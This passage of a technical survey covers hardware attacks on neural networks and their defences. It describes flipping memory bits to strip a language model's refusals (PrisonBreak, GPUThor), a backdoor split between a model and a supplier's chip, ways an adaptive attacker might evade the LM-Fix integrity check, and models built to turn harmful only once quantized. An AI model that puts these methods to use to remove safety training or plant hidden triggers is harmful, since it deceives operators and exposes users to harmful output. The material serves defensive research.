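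In INT8, with the step of 0.005 from the earlier example, the chip stores 0.01 as the whole number 2. The top bit is worth 128 steps, so flipping it changes the stored number from 2 to −126 and the weight from 0.01 to −0.63. No flip in INT8 can move a weight by more than 128 steps.

| Format | A weight of 0.01 after the flip that moves it furthest |
|---|---|
| FP32 and BF16 | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
| FP16 | 655 |
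| FP8 (E4M3, scaled) | 0.16 |
| INT8 | −0.63 |
| INT4 | −0.73 |

The last three rows assume a group whose largest weight is 0.635. FP8 has an exponent, but its weights normally share a scale factor that puts the largest one near the format's maximum of 448. A flip can change some smaller weights by more than the one in the table, but it can't push any weight beyond the maximum the scale allows. A single flip can also turn a few FP8 values into NaN. The scale factor is a weak point of all three formats because software usually stores it as a floating-point number, and a flip in its exponent changes every weight in the group.

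An attacker who wants a model to keep working but behave differently needs smaller changes than the largest a flipped bit can cause. A weight of 3.4 × 10³⁶ overflows when the chip multiplies it by an activation of 1,000, and the operator will probably notice if the model returns NaN.

### Image classifiers and formats that limit the damage

Engineers had long known that neural networks tolerate a good deal of random damage to their weights. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, found that flipping a single well-chosen bit can still ruin a network. Most of the 19 image classifiers they tested had at least one weight in which flipping one bit destroyed more than 90% of the accuracy. These networks stored their weights in floating point, where flipping an exponent bit can do the kind of damage shown above.

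Quantized networks were only slightly harder to break. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan attacked networks with 4-bit, 6-bit and 8-bit integer weights. Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues recount in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) that 13 chosen flips reduced ResNet-18, a common classifier with millions of weights, to nearly random guessing. Random flips did far less harm. The integer format prevented any single flip from being catastrophic, but an attacker who knew the weights could combine several moderately damaging ones.

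He, Rakin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, trained networks with one-bit weights. A flip can then only reverse a weight's sign, and all weights in a layer have the same size, so an attacker cannot cause an unusually large change by choosing a particular weight. They also tried a milder version that kept more bits per weight but used a training penalty to pull the weights towards two values. With their defences, an attacker needed about 19 times as many flips to break one network and 480 times as many to break another. Binarization had a poor record as a defence against altered pictures, mostly because of gradient masking. The case for using it against bit flips is stronger, because the format itself limits what one flip can do, whatever the attack.

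Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, trained networks to tolerate random bit errors, such as those that appear when engineers lower a memory's voltage to save power. They flipped random bits in the quantized weights during training, so the network learned to classify correctly despite the errors. They also clipped the weights to a narrow range, which makes the network depend on many small weights instead of a few large ones, so each error matters less. But random errors are much easier to withstand than bit flips chosen by an attacker, and robustness to random errors doesn't guarantee robustness to an attack.

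### Jailbreaking a language model with flipped bits

Most of this early work aimed to ruin a classifier's accuracy. In *PRISONBREAK*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) asked whether flipping a few bits could remove a language model's trained refusals and leave its other abilities intact. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, all stored in FP16, on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. A separate classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

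The unaltered models gave harmful answers to 9% of the requests on average. After 5 to 25 simulated bit flips, the attack success rate rose to 80–98%, depending on the model. Average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by only 2.3 percentage points, so a customer using the model for ordinary tasks might not notice the change. After the flips, users could get harmful answers without a special prompt. By comparison, a well-known attack that adds a computed string of text to the prompt succeeded 52% of the time on average.

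In a second experiment, they caused the flips with Rowhammer on an A6000. They found only ten bits in the tested memory that would flip, far fewer than in earlier attacks on ordinary computer memory. The attack still succeeded on all five models they tried.

| Model | Harmful answers before (%) | Simulated flips (%) | Flips on a real GPU (%) | Change in general accuracy, real GPU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
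| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | 12.0 | 94.3 | 91.2 | −2.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.1 | 85.5 | 77.4 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3 | 86.8 | 70.4 | −6.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8.2 | 86.8 | 81.1 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 13.8 | 93.1 | 69.2 | −2.4 |

The real attack required the attacker's program to share a GPU with the victim's model, the GPU's error correction to be off, and the system to use particular memory-management software. The attacker also had to know the model's weights. Many services run a published model or a further-trained version of one, so an attacker may know the weights or have similar ones. When Coalson and colleagues chose the flips on an earlier training stage of Tulu 3 and applied them to the finished model, 70% of requests still succeeded. When the models had less in common, the rate fell to between 16% and 49%.

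Larger models were no safer, although studies of image classifiers had found that size helps. The attack had its highest success rate, 98%, on Llama 3 70B, after 18 flips. More safety training slightly raised the number of flips needed, from between 5 and 20 for Vicuna models, which had the simplest training, to between 13 and 25 for the others.

Coalson and colleagues also tested four defences that don't require expensive retraining, and adapted the attack to three of them.

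| Defence | No defence (%) | Ordinary attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of activations | 87.2 | 87.2 | not tested |
| Reset weights that leave their layer's original range | 87.2 | 9.6 | 70.2 |
| Combine the model with a version trained to be safer | 88.9 | 41.5 | 86.0 |
| Tell the model to consider the user's intention first | 88.9 | 7.8 | 88.7 |

The second defence is the most informative about number formats. It undoes the large jumps in a weight's value that flipping an exponent bit causes. Against the ordinary attack, it brought the success rate back to that of an unaltered model. The adaptive attacker used only flips that kept each weight within its layer's original range, and still succeeded 70% of the time. Integer formats and scaled FP8 limit weights in a similar way, which suggests that they too should make the attack harder without preventing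 it.

### Formats compared

Zahran and colleagues tested this directly by simulating bit flips in three language models, each stored in FP16, FP8, INT8 and INT4. They again measured harmful answers on HarmBench.

| Attack success rate (%) after 25 / 150 flips | FP16 | FP8 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.8 / 84.9 | 13.2 / 57.2 | 51.6 / 86.2 | 84.3 / 84.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.2 / 93.1 | 3.1 / 1.3 | 25.8 / 74.2 | 41.5 / 84.9 |
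| Phi-4-mini | 91.8 / 86.8 | 17.0 / 66.7 | 32.1 / 79.9 | 80.5 / 81.1 |

The 8-bit formats raised the number of flips an attacker needed. INT8 mainly delayed the attack, since after 150 flips INT8 models gave harmful answers to at least 74% of requests. FP8 gave more protection, and on Llama 3 8B the attack failed completely. INT4 gave little protection on two of the three models, even at 25 flips. In the worked example above, the weight also moves least in FP8 and most in INT4, but the difference between INT8 and INT4 there is small and probably can't explain the whole gap in protection.

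Some of the apparent protection may be due to a weak attack. Zahran and colleagues used the straight-through estimator for the quantized models, and the attack on the 8-bit formats was generally more successful when they guided it with more examples. They also flipped bits only in the weights, not in the scale factors. A stronger attack might therefore do better against FP8 than this one did.

The measured rate of harmful answers depends on the judge. Before any bits were flipped in the FP8 version of Llama 3 8B, two automated judges rated about 3% to 4% of its answers as harmful, while a third rated 60% of the same answers as harmful. Coalson and colleagues saw a related problem in a simpler attack they used for comparison. The classifier often counted repetitive nonsense as harmful because the model had not refused.

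An intruder might instead alter the FP16 copy of a model that a company later quantizes for its customers. Zahran and colleagues applied 150 bit flips to two FP16 models and then quantized them. The attack's success rate on Llama 3.2 3B went from 84.9% to 83.6% in FP8, 84.3% in INT8 and 39.6% in INT4. On Phi-4-mini it stayed at 86.8% in FP8, rose to 89.3% in INT8 and fell to 62.3% in INT4. Eight-bit rounding is too fine to remove changes of this size. INT4 removed part of the effect, but the attacked models were still far less safe than INT4 versions of the unaltered models, which gave harmful answers to 16% and 8% of requests.

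INT4 was the weakest of the quantized formats against bit flips in the stored model, but the strongest when the attack came before conversion. A developer choosing a format for protection would need to know which attack to expect.

### Error-correcting memory

Memory with error-correcting code (ECC) stores check bits alongside the data and uses them to find and repair flips. On NVIDIA's workstation GPUs, one check byte appears to protect every 16 bytes, which hold eight FP16 weights. If one bit in such a block flips, the GPU corrects it and the program continues. If two flip, the GPU detects the error but can't repair it, so it stops the running programs. If three or more flip, the GPU may make the wrong repair and let the program continue with corrupted data. The check bytes take up 6.25% of the memory, and ECC can slow the GPU by up to 10%, so some operators leave it off.

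ECC would have corrected the isolated flips in the GPUHammer experiments, and enabling it became the standard advice. NVIDIA told customers to turn it on for workstation and data-centre cards from several generations, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. In *GPUHammer*, a December 2025 security notice, AMD listed its products with GDDR6, the type of memory in the A6000, and pointed to ECC as protection.

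In 2026, the GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach attacks went beyond damaging a model and used flipped bits in GPU memory to take control of the host computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, researchers found that most of the 25 GPUs they tested with GDDR6 memory were vulnerable, while cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 resisted. Enabling ECC still stopped all of these attacks.

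ECC did not stop the next attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). With ECC off, *GPUThor* caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer* and 758 in *GDDRHammer*. In tests across four models of workstation card, two bits flipped in the same 16-byte block in 387 cases, and three did in two cases. ECC would have corrected more than 99% of the roughly 190,000 flips in these tests, but there were so many flips that the remaining cases were enough for an attack.

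With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each one made the GPU unusable until a reset, so an attacker could keep interrupting every other customer on the card. The team also gained full control of the host computer while ECC was on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that this takeover works on all four cards, but the team demonstrated it only on the A6000. The cloud provider of the other three did not let them switch ECC on.

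NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that runs shared computing for scientists, summarised it for its members. NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of the computer's main memory a device can reach, and says ECC alone is not a complete solution. It also advises operators to watch for a rise in corrected errors and to review which customers share a GPU. A driver update can't fully fix the problem, because the fault is in the memory chips. The IOMMU blocks only some versions of the takeover. Lin and colleagues took over the host with the IOMMU enabled, using a three-bit error that ECC had wrongly repaired.

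GPUThor produced no bit flips on the tested cards with HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100. The A100 uses the same class of error correction, so a three-bit error could in principle get past it, but nobody has yet shown a way to cause one on that card. Many large language models run on GPUs with HBM, so the demonstrated risk is greatest for smaller models on shared workstation cards.

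GPUThor also changes the risk of jailbreaks through flipped bits. PrisonBreak required about twenty precise flips, and ECC would have repaired any flip that was the only one in its block. Nobody has demonstrated the same jailbreak with ECC on. But an intruder who controls the host computer can overwrite the weights directly, and then no number format offers any protection.

### Checking a model while it runs

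An operator can also test whether the model in memory is still the original. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a fixed test input and checks that its last layer's output exactly matches a stored copy from the intact model. Because the check examines this output before the model picks a token, it can detect a flip that wouldn't alter the chosen word. It can also catch errors in the GPU's cache or arithmetic, which a comparison of the stored weights with the original file would miss.

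They flipped 500,000 random single bits in each of ten models. A longer test input catches more of them but takes more time.

| Model and format | Detected with 1 token (%) | Detected with 200 tokens (%) | Extra time, 200 tokens (%) | Detected with 1,000 tokens (%) | Extra time, 1,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, FP32 | 47.6 | 96.6 | 7.7 | 98.9 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, FP8 | 8.1 | 97.1 | 2.2 | 99.2 | 8.9 |
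| Phi-4-mini, INT8 | 34.8 | 99.8 | 1.4 | 99.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 | 18.9 | 93.6 | 4.0 | 98.1 | 17.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 24.3 | 91.1 | 1.0 | 97.7 | 3.5 |

These times apply when the system runs the check after every prompt. Most of the flips it missed were in the lowest bits of a weight, where the change is so small that later rounding can remove it. The missed flips had no meaningful effect on how well the model predicted text. When several bits flipped at once, its detection rate was close to 100%. On Llama 3.2 3B in FP8, the check caught every tested version of PrisonBreak and of the attack by Zahran and colleagues.

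Once the check finds a fault, LM-Fix identifies the changed weights and restores them from redundant data, which takes between 1.9% and 5% of the model's memory. This was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. The speed matters most for devices that would otherwise have to download the model again over a poor connection.

The comparison has to be exact, so rounding differences between GPU types, or between busy and quiet times on one server, could cause a mismatch even when there is no fault. The reference copy therefore has to come from the same platform and use the same test settings.

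Neither of the two attacks in the test was designed to evade LM-Fix. An adaptive attacker would look for flips that remove refusals but leave the test output unchanged, or would alter the reference copy. Finding such flips may be difficult, because few random flips go unnoticed, but nobody has reported trying. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that an operator could run the check only every few minutes, since flipping a useful bit in GPU memory took about 30 hours per section of memory in the GPUHammer experiments. That figure is out of date. The Next Web reports that GPUThor's method can take over the host in 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours for GPUHammer's.

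Another way to reduce the overhead would be to protect only the weights that matter most for safety. Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, looked for such weights in Llama 2 7B. When they set 0.19% of the model's weights to zero, all in one type of layer, the model stopped refusing 53% of harmful requests, while its accuracy on general benchmarks fell only from 52.2% to 51.6%. They counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, which is a looser standard than HarmBench's. The result is not a hardware attack, because 0.19% of this model is about 13 million weights, far more than anyone could change with Rowhammer. It doesn't yet support selective protection either, because PrisonBreak's flips fell disproportionately in a different type of layer, and an operator who guarded only the region Karamat and Chamon identified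 would have missed many of them.

All of these checks assume that the chip does what its designer says. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) considers a supplier who prepares both a customer's model and the specialised chip that will run it, and plants half of a backdoor in each. On a trusted chip, the altered model behaves normally. On the supplier's chip, a small added circuit detects a trigger and changes a few activations so that the model gives the attacker's chosen response. In tests with three models, the attack succeeded up to 99.5% of the time when the trigger was in the prompt, and up to 99.9% of the time when the model produced the trigger in its own answer, where a filter on incoming prompts would not have detected it. Both rates come from tests in which the attacker wanted the model to refuse particular requests.

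No bit in memory flips in this attack, so ECC has nothing to correct. (Möller and colleagues did use flipped bits in a related attack, to tune a backdoor that responds to the type of chip.) A check like LM-Fix would probably miss the attack described here, because the test input doesn't contain the trigger and the weights match the copy the supplier delivered. The attack also evaded representative tools that inspect models and chip designs separately. To find it, a customer would have to test the model and the chip together, with inputs that happen to set off the trigger.

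## Chips that compute with errors, from 2020

Error-correcting memory and checks like LM-Fix are meant to keep hardware errors out of a model. From 2020, several research groups instead used chips that make errors by design, reasoning that an adversarial example computed for an exact chip might fail on an inexact one. Such chips could also save power, which is the usual reason for building approximate circuits, and neural networks tolerate many of the errors they introduce.

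### A multiplier built from simplified adders

In *Defensive Approximation* (2020), Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues replaced the multipliers in an image classifier with simpler ones whose results are usually wrong. A chip can multiply two mantissas much as people multiply on paper. It writes down a shifted copy of the first number for every 1 in the second, then adds up the copies. Small circuits called full adders do the adding. Each takes two bits, A and B, and a carry bit from an earlier addition, and returns a sum bit and a new carry bit, which is worth twice as much as the sum bit.

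The simplified adder ignores the incoming carry and sets Sum = B and Carry = A. It contains only two buffers and no logic.

| A | B | Carry in | Exact carry, sum | Simplified carry, sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | none |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | none |
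| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | none |

Four of the eight rows in the simplified adder's truth table are wrong. The exact adder returns A + B + carry in, while the simplified one returns 2A + B, so the error is always A minus the carry in. This error depends on the numbers being multiplied. The same two numbers always produce the same error, but a slightly different pair can produce a very different one.

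A full multiplier contains hundreds of these adders, and their errors build up. In 100 million random multiplications of numbers between −1 and 1, the result was too large in absolute value 96% of the time, and larger products had larger errors. The average relative error was about 33%. The design computes the exponent exactly, because an error there can change a number by many orders of magnitude.

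The classifiers still worked almost as well as before, without retraining. The accuracy of LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, fell from 97.93% to 97.67% on MNIST. The accuracy of AlexNet, a somewhat larger network, fell from 81% to 80% on CIFAR-10. The new multiplier used 51% less energy and took 71% less time than an exact one.

### Results on LeNet-5 and AlexNet

Guesmi and colleagues first tested transferred attacks. They computed adversarial examples on the exact network, kept those that fooled it, and ran them on the approximate version. In a black-box test on LeNet-5, the attacker trained a substitute network on the approximate classifier's outputs and used the substitute to compute the examples.

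| Attack success rate on the approximate network (%) | LeNet-5, transferred | AlexNet, transferred | LeNet-5, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12 | 38 | 22 |
| PGD | 28 | 31 | 0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepFool (seeks the smallest change that alters the label) | 17 | 35 | 25 |
| HopSkipJump (sees only the label) | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Average of all eight attacks | 13 | 30 | 14 |

Every rate was 100% on the exact networks. The team summarised the transferred results as a reduction of 87% for LeNet-5 and 71.5% for AlexNet, but the individual AlexNet figures average 70.25%.

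In the white-box test, the attacker knew the weights and the multiplier design. No such chip existed, so the team simulated every approximate multiplication in software. One adversarial example took five to six days to compute, so they tested only two attacks, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, on a small number of MNIST images. Both attacks still worked but needed more visible changes. The signal-to-noise ratio of the altered images was up to 4 decibels lower for Carlini–Wagner and up to 7.8 decibels lower for DeepFool, or about 2.5 and 6 times as much squared error.

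The proposed explanation is that the multiplier makes the classifier more confident by inflating large products most. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image and produces a large number wherever the image resembles the filter, so the inflation makes close matches stand out more. On 1,000 test digits, the approximate network gave its top answer a probability more than 0.8 higher than the runner-up's in 74.5% of cases, compared with fewer than 20% for the exact network.

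This explanation also gives a reason for doubt, because inflated scores push probabilities towards 0 and 1, which is how the binarized networks tested by Gupta and Ajanthan masked their gradients. In a longer follow-up, *Defending with Errors* (2022), Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues built a BF16 version of the multiplier that was faster to simulate and ran white-box FGSM and PGD attacks against it. On MNIST with ε = 0.5, the defended network kept 80% accuracy under FGSM and 85% under PGD.

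Those figures are implausibly good. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn the whole image the same shade of grey, leaving no digit for a classifier to read. A working attack would have reduced accuracy to about 10%. PGD also did less damage than FGSM, although it is normally the stronger attack. Guesmi and colleagues themselves found that the gradient had shrunk to almost zero for many images.

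They accept that an adaptive attack is possible, because the error for a given input never changes. An attacker could use a smooth function in place of the multiplier when computing gradients. Imitating the BF16 version needn't be slow, because each mantissa has only 128 possible values, so a table of 16,384 entries would hold every product of two mantissas.

Deeper networks also tolerated the errors less well. When every layer used approximate arithmetic, accuracy fell by 14% for AlexNet and 26% for VGG-11, and the team had to restore exact arithmetic in the first layer to recover most of the lost accuracy.

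### Other approximate multipliers

If errors in general protect a classifier, other approximate circuits should too. Siddique and Hoque (2021) tested this in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?* They built versions of LeNet-5 and AlexNet with different 8-bit approximate multipliers from a public library, and generated ten kinds of attack against the exact networks.

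Some approximate networks did better than the exact one under some attacks, but many did worse. An attack that only reduces an image's contrast lowered the exact LeNet-5's accuracy by 0.06% and one approximate version's by 53%. A PGD attack with ε = 0.05, small enough to be hard to notice, lowered the exact network's accuracy by 1% and an approximate one's by 23%. On AlexNet, the gradient-based attacks affected the exact and approximate versions about equally.

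The two studies also found opposite effects of error size. In Siddique and Hoque's tests, multipliers with larger average errors made LeNet-5 less robust. Guesmi and colleagues had found that attacks transferred less often to their multiplier than to a more accurate approximate design, at average rates of 13% and 22%. The pattern of the errors may matter more than their size, since the more accurate design inflated only 34% of products.

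Siddique and Hoque's results refute the general claim that approximation protects a network. They don't show whether the multiplier built from Sum = B and Carry = A protects one, because Siddique and Hoque did not test it. Their attacker knew nothing about the approximate chip, so the losses they measured came from attacks that were not adapted to it.

### Matching the errors to the model's confidence

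Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *DNNShield*, found a simple way past fixed errors. An ordinary attack stops soon after the label changes, which leaves the altered image close to the boundary between two labels, where a small error can push it back. But the Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting, k, for how far the wrong label must lead:

loss = max(highest score of any other label − score of the target label, −k)

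With k = 0, the attack stops once the target label leads, whereas with k = 70 it continues until the target leads by 70. The resulting image can still look unchanged to a person, but it lies so far inside the wrong region that small errors no longer matter.

The team rebuilt earlier defences for VGG16 and ResNet50, two much larger classifiers trained on ImageNet. These defences included the random precision switching of Fu and colleagues and a version of Defensive Approximation that used multipliers from the same library as Siddique and Hoque's. As attack confidence increased, the share of altered images that the defences classified correctly fell below 20%. When the team injected larger fixed errors, strong enough to detect most of the altered images, the system also flagged 80% of the unaltered ones.

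DNNShield instead adjusts the errors to each image, and tries only to detect an attack, without recovering the right label:

1. The chip runs the exact model and notes how confident the answer is.
2. It runs the model again with some weights left out. Higher confidence means that more weights are dropped. The chip picks a random rate for each filter and drops the filter's smallest weights.
3. It adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities, Σ |p_exact − p_noisy|. Altered images usually show a larger total.
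4. If the total is clearly low or clearly high, the chip accepts or rejects the image. This settles about 80% of cases. Otherwise it runs the model again with new random rates and averages the totals, up to a limit of four or eight runs. If the result is still unclear, it accepts the image.

| Defence | Attacks detected, VGG16 / ResNet50 (%) | False alarms, VGG16 / ResNet50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate multiplier | 36 / 15 | 29 / 19 |
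| Feature squeezing (compares the answer with answers for simplified copies of the image) | 55 / 79 | 6 / 3 |
| DNNShield | 86 / 88 | 6 / 6 |

DNNShield's advantage was greatest against confident attacks. For one such attack on VGG16, it detected 93% of the altered images, while feature squeezing detected 4%. The prototype took 1.5 to 2 times as long per image as an unprotected accelerator. The 6% false-alarm rate may be a bigger obstacle, because a car camera that checks 30 frames a second would raise almost two false alarms every second.

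Samavatian and colleagues also designed attacks against their own defence. The main one searches for an altered image whose probabilities closely match those of a real image of the target class, in the hope that it will also respond to errors like a real image. At a moderate setting, every attempt fooled the classifier, but DNNShield detected 95% of them on VGG16 and 84% on ResNet50. At the strongest setting, detection on ResNet50 fell to 39%, but only 31% of attempts fooled the classifier and the changes to the images were plainly visible. If the detection rates apply to the successful attempts, about 16% of all attempts on ResNet50 at the moderate setting and 19% at the strongest both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

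### Faults from low voltage

Approximate multipliers repeat their errors, and DNNShield needs extra circuits to vary them. Lowering a chip's supply voltage produces faults with less overhead. Transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so some results aren't ready when the chip reads them and a few bits come out wrong. Stutz and colleagues had trained networks to tolerate such errors in memory. *Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) proposed using these faults to detect adversarial inputs, and reported a detection rate above 90% for several leading attacks.

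The faults depend on tiny manufacturing differences, so each device has its own pattern. According to the paper, this makes the defence robust against attackers who know about it, because someone who buys the same model of phone won't get the same errors. The variation also means that the defence works better on some devices than on others. A manufacturer would have to find a voltage for each device that is low enough to cause useful faults but high enough to leave normal answers intact. Someone who has the device and can run it as often as they like can learn its pattern.

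### Multiplying with electric currents

Analog in-memory chips produce errors without anyone adding them. They store each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, which is a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages. Each device passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up:

current on wire j = Σ (conductance of device i on wire j × voltage i)

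An analog chip that stores weights as conductances can perform a whole row of multiplications and additions at once, without moving the weights out of memory. But the chip can't set a conductance exactly, the conductance fluctuates between readings, and the circuits that measure the currents add noise.

*On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) studied whether such deviations protect a network, and several other groups followed. Most of this work relied on simulation. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2024) found that training a network to cope with device faults also made it more robust to attacks, even when the training only roughly anticipated the faults. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the training, which would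 help on any chip.

*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) reports the first such tests on a real analog chip, IBM's HERMES, which has 64 cores and room for about 4.2 million weights. The team trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, retrained it with added noise, and attacked it on several platforms with PGD, the Square Attack and an attack that changes only a few pixels. They counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

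| Platform | Accuracy on clean images (%) |
|---|---|
| Original network, FP32 | 88.42 |
| Retrained with noise, FP32 | 87.80 |
| Digital chip, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (simulated) | 86.56 |
| Analog chip (real) | 84.31 |

The order was the same for robustness, with the original network the easiest to fool and the analog chip the hardest. Retraining alone gave some protection and the analog noise added more, but accuracy fell by about 4 points. Two of the three attacks use no gradients, so gradient masking can't easily explain the result. However, the comparison favoured the analog chip in one respect, because the team computed those attacks on a software model of the chip but attacked each of the other platforms directly.

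They then gave the attacker the chip itself. The attacker sends 2,000 random inputs through each block of weights, records the outputs, and looks for the weights that explain them best:

estimated weights = the Ĝ that minimises Σ ‖Ĝx − y‖

Here x is an input and y is the noisy output the chip returned. Much of the random noise cancels over 2,000 measurements, which leaves the weights this particular chip holds, including the errors made in storing them. The attacker uses these weights to compute gradients and runs each new version of the image on the real chip.

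These attacks succeeded more often than the ones computed on the software model, but less often than direct attacks on the digital chip. Some protection therefore remained even when the attacker had full access. The attack was also slow. An image computed for one chip is tailored to that chip's errors, so it is less useful against thousands of others.

In simulations, Lammie and colleagues compared noise that is fixed when the weights are stored with noise that changes at every reading. For the same loss of accuracy, both gave equal protection against PGD. This is surprising, because an attacker can measure a fixed error once and then allow for it. The attacks may have been too weak to exploit the difference. The team expects the protection to shrink as engineers make analog chips more precise, unless designers deliberately keep some of the noise.

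### Averaging over many runs

Expectation over Transformation, which averages gradients over random draws, can remove much of the benefit of randomness. Each run produces the average gradient plus a random error. If the errors in n runs are independent and have a typical size of σ, their average has a typical size of σ / √n.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each pixel's slope. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is +1 and the random error has a standard deviation of 5. A single run then gives the correct sign only about 58% of the time. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.5 and gives the correct sign about 98% of the time. The attack takes 100 times as much computation, which is practical for someone who owns the device. When each device has its own fixed errors, the attacker can instead average over several devices and search for an image that fools most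 of them.

DNNShield is the only defence in this section with a reported test of this kind. Samavatian and colleagues added random errors at each step of the attack, matched to the model's confidence as in the defence, and found that the attack never converged on a successful image. It also failed with fixed noise. They left this experiment out of their table of adaptive attacks, so it is hard to judge how thorough the averaging was. An attack that fails to converge may need more runs per step. Lammie and colleagues averaged when they estimated the chip's weights, but their attack then used a single noisy run for each step, so a stronger version remains untried.

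Averaging doesn't remove everything. The finished image still has to fool the classifier under new random errors, and an image that works for most of them usually needs larger changes. Samavatian and colleagues cite a theorem by Cohen and others that makes this exact in one case. Suppose a defender adds Gaussian noise (noise that follows the bell curve) with standard deviation σ to an image many times and takes the most common label. No change to the image smaller than R can then alter that label:

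R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(P₂))

P₁ and P₂ are the shares of runs that give the most common and second most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, P₁ = 0.9 and P₂ = 0.1, R is 0.64. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this is a change of about 3 steps per colour value on the 0–255 scale. This protection holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the chip.

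The theorem requires Gaussian noise on the input and a vote over many runs. Dropped weights, low-voltage faults and analog noise arise in other parts of the calculation and have different distributions, so none of the chips described here has this guarantee.

### Evidence on language models

Research on approximate hardware has concentrated on images. *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, a survey by Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues (2022), found that most studies tested only convolutional networks. Analog computing is the only defence in this section with a reported test on text.

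Lammie and colleagues simulated their chip running RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights that doesn't write answers. In this test it read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Its accuracy fell from 86.20% in FP32 to 81.96% on the simulated chip, and an attack that replaces words succeeded less often than on the digital platforms. The attack was meant to preserve meaning, but one altered sentence asked about a "movie" where the original asked about museums and art galleries, so a changed answer isn't always a mistake.

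The model would have needed about 30 HERMES chips, and a chatbot with 7 billion weights would need almost 1,700. The test included no harmful requests, so it gives no direct evidence about jailbreaks.

The errors that ordinary chips already introduce into language models' computations are probably too small to help. When Guesmi and colleagues ran AlexNet in standard BF16, every FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner example that had fooled the FP32 version also fooled the BF16 version. Larger random errors would have the same weakness as random precision switching, since a user can send the same prompt again.

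Errors could also damage a model's refusals. When Karamat and Chamon removed certain weights from Llama 2 7B, the model lost many of its refusals but almost none of its general accuracy. They chose those weights deliberately, and random errors would probably do less harm. But a developer who checked only a model's accuracy on an error-prone chip could miss a loss of safety training.

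## Behaviour that changes with the number format, from 2021

Even on chips that compute correctly, a model can lose its safety training when someone quantizes it, which means converting it to a smaller number format. Developers often test a model in 16 or 32 bits, and users then quantize it to fit a laptop or a phone. Accuracy barely changes at eight bits, so people can easily treat the two versions as the same model. Since 2021, researchers have built models that behave well before quantization and badly after it. Others have found that ordinary quantization can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

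### Many weights, one rounded value

In the earlier INT8 example, with its step of 0.005, every weight between 0.1225 and 0.1275 rounds to 0.125, including the original 0.1234. Anyone can move the original weight within that interval without changing the quantized model. With the INT4 step of 0.0907, the interval around the same weight runs from 0.0454 to 0.1361, about 18 times as wide. Only the largest weight in each group has to stay fixed, because it sets the scale for the others.

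*Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (Dong, Li and Guo, 2025) illustrates the danger with a single weight. Suppose quantization rounds the weight to a whole number, and the model behaves harmfully whenever the weight is 6.0 or more.

```
Weight       4.5                 5.5       6.0       6.5
Rounds to     |-------- 5 --------|-------- 6 --------|
As published  |------------ safe -----------| harmful |
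As quantized  |------ safe -------|----- harmful -----|
```

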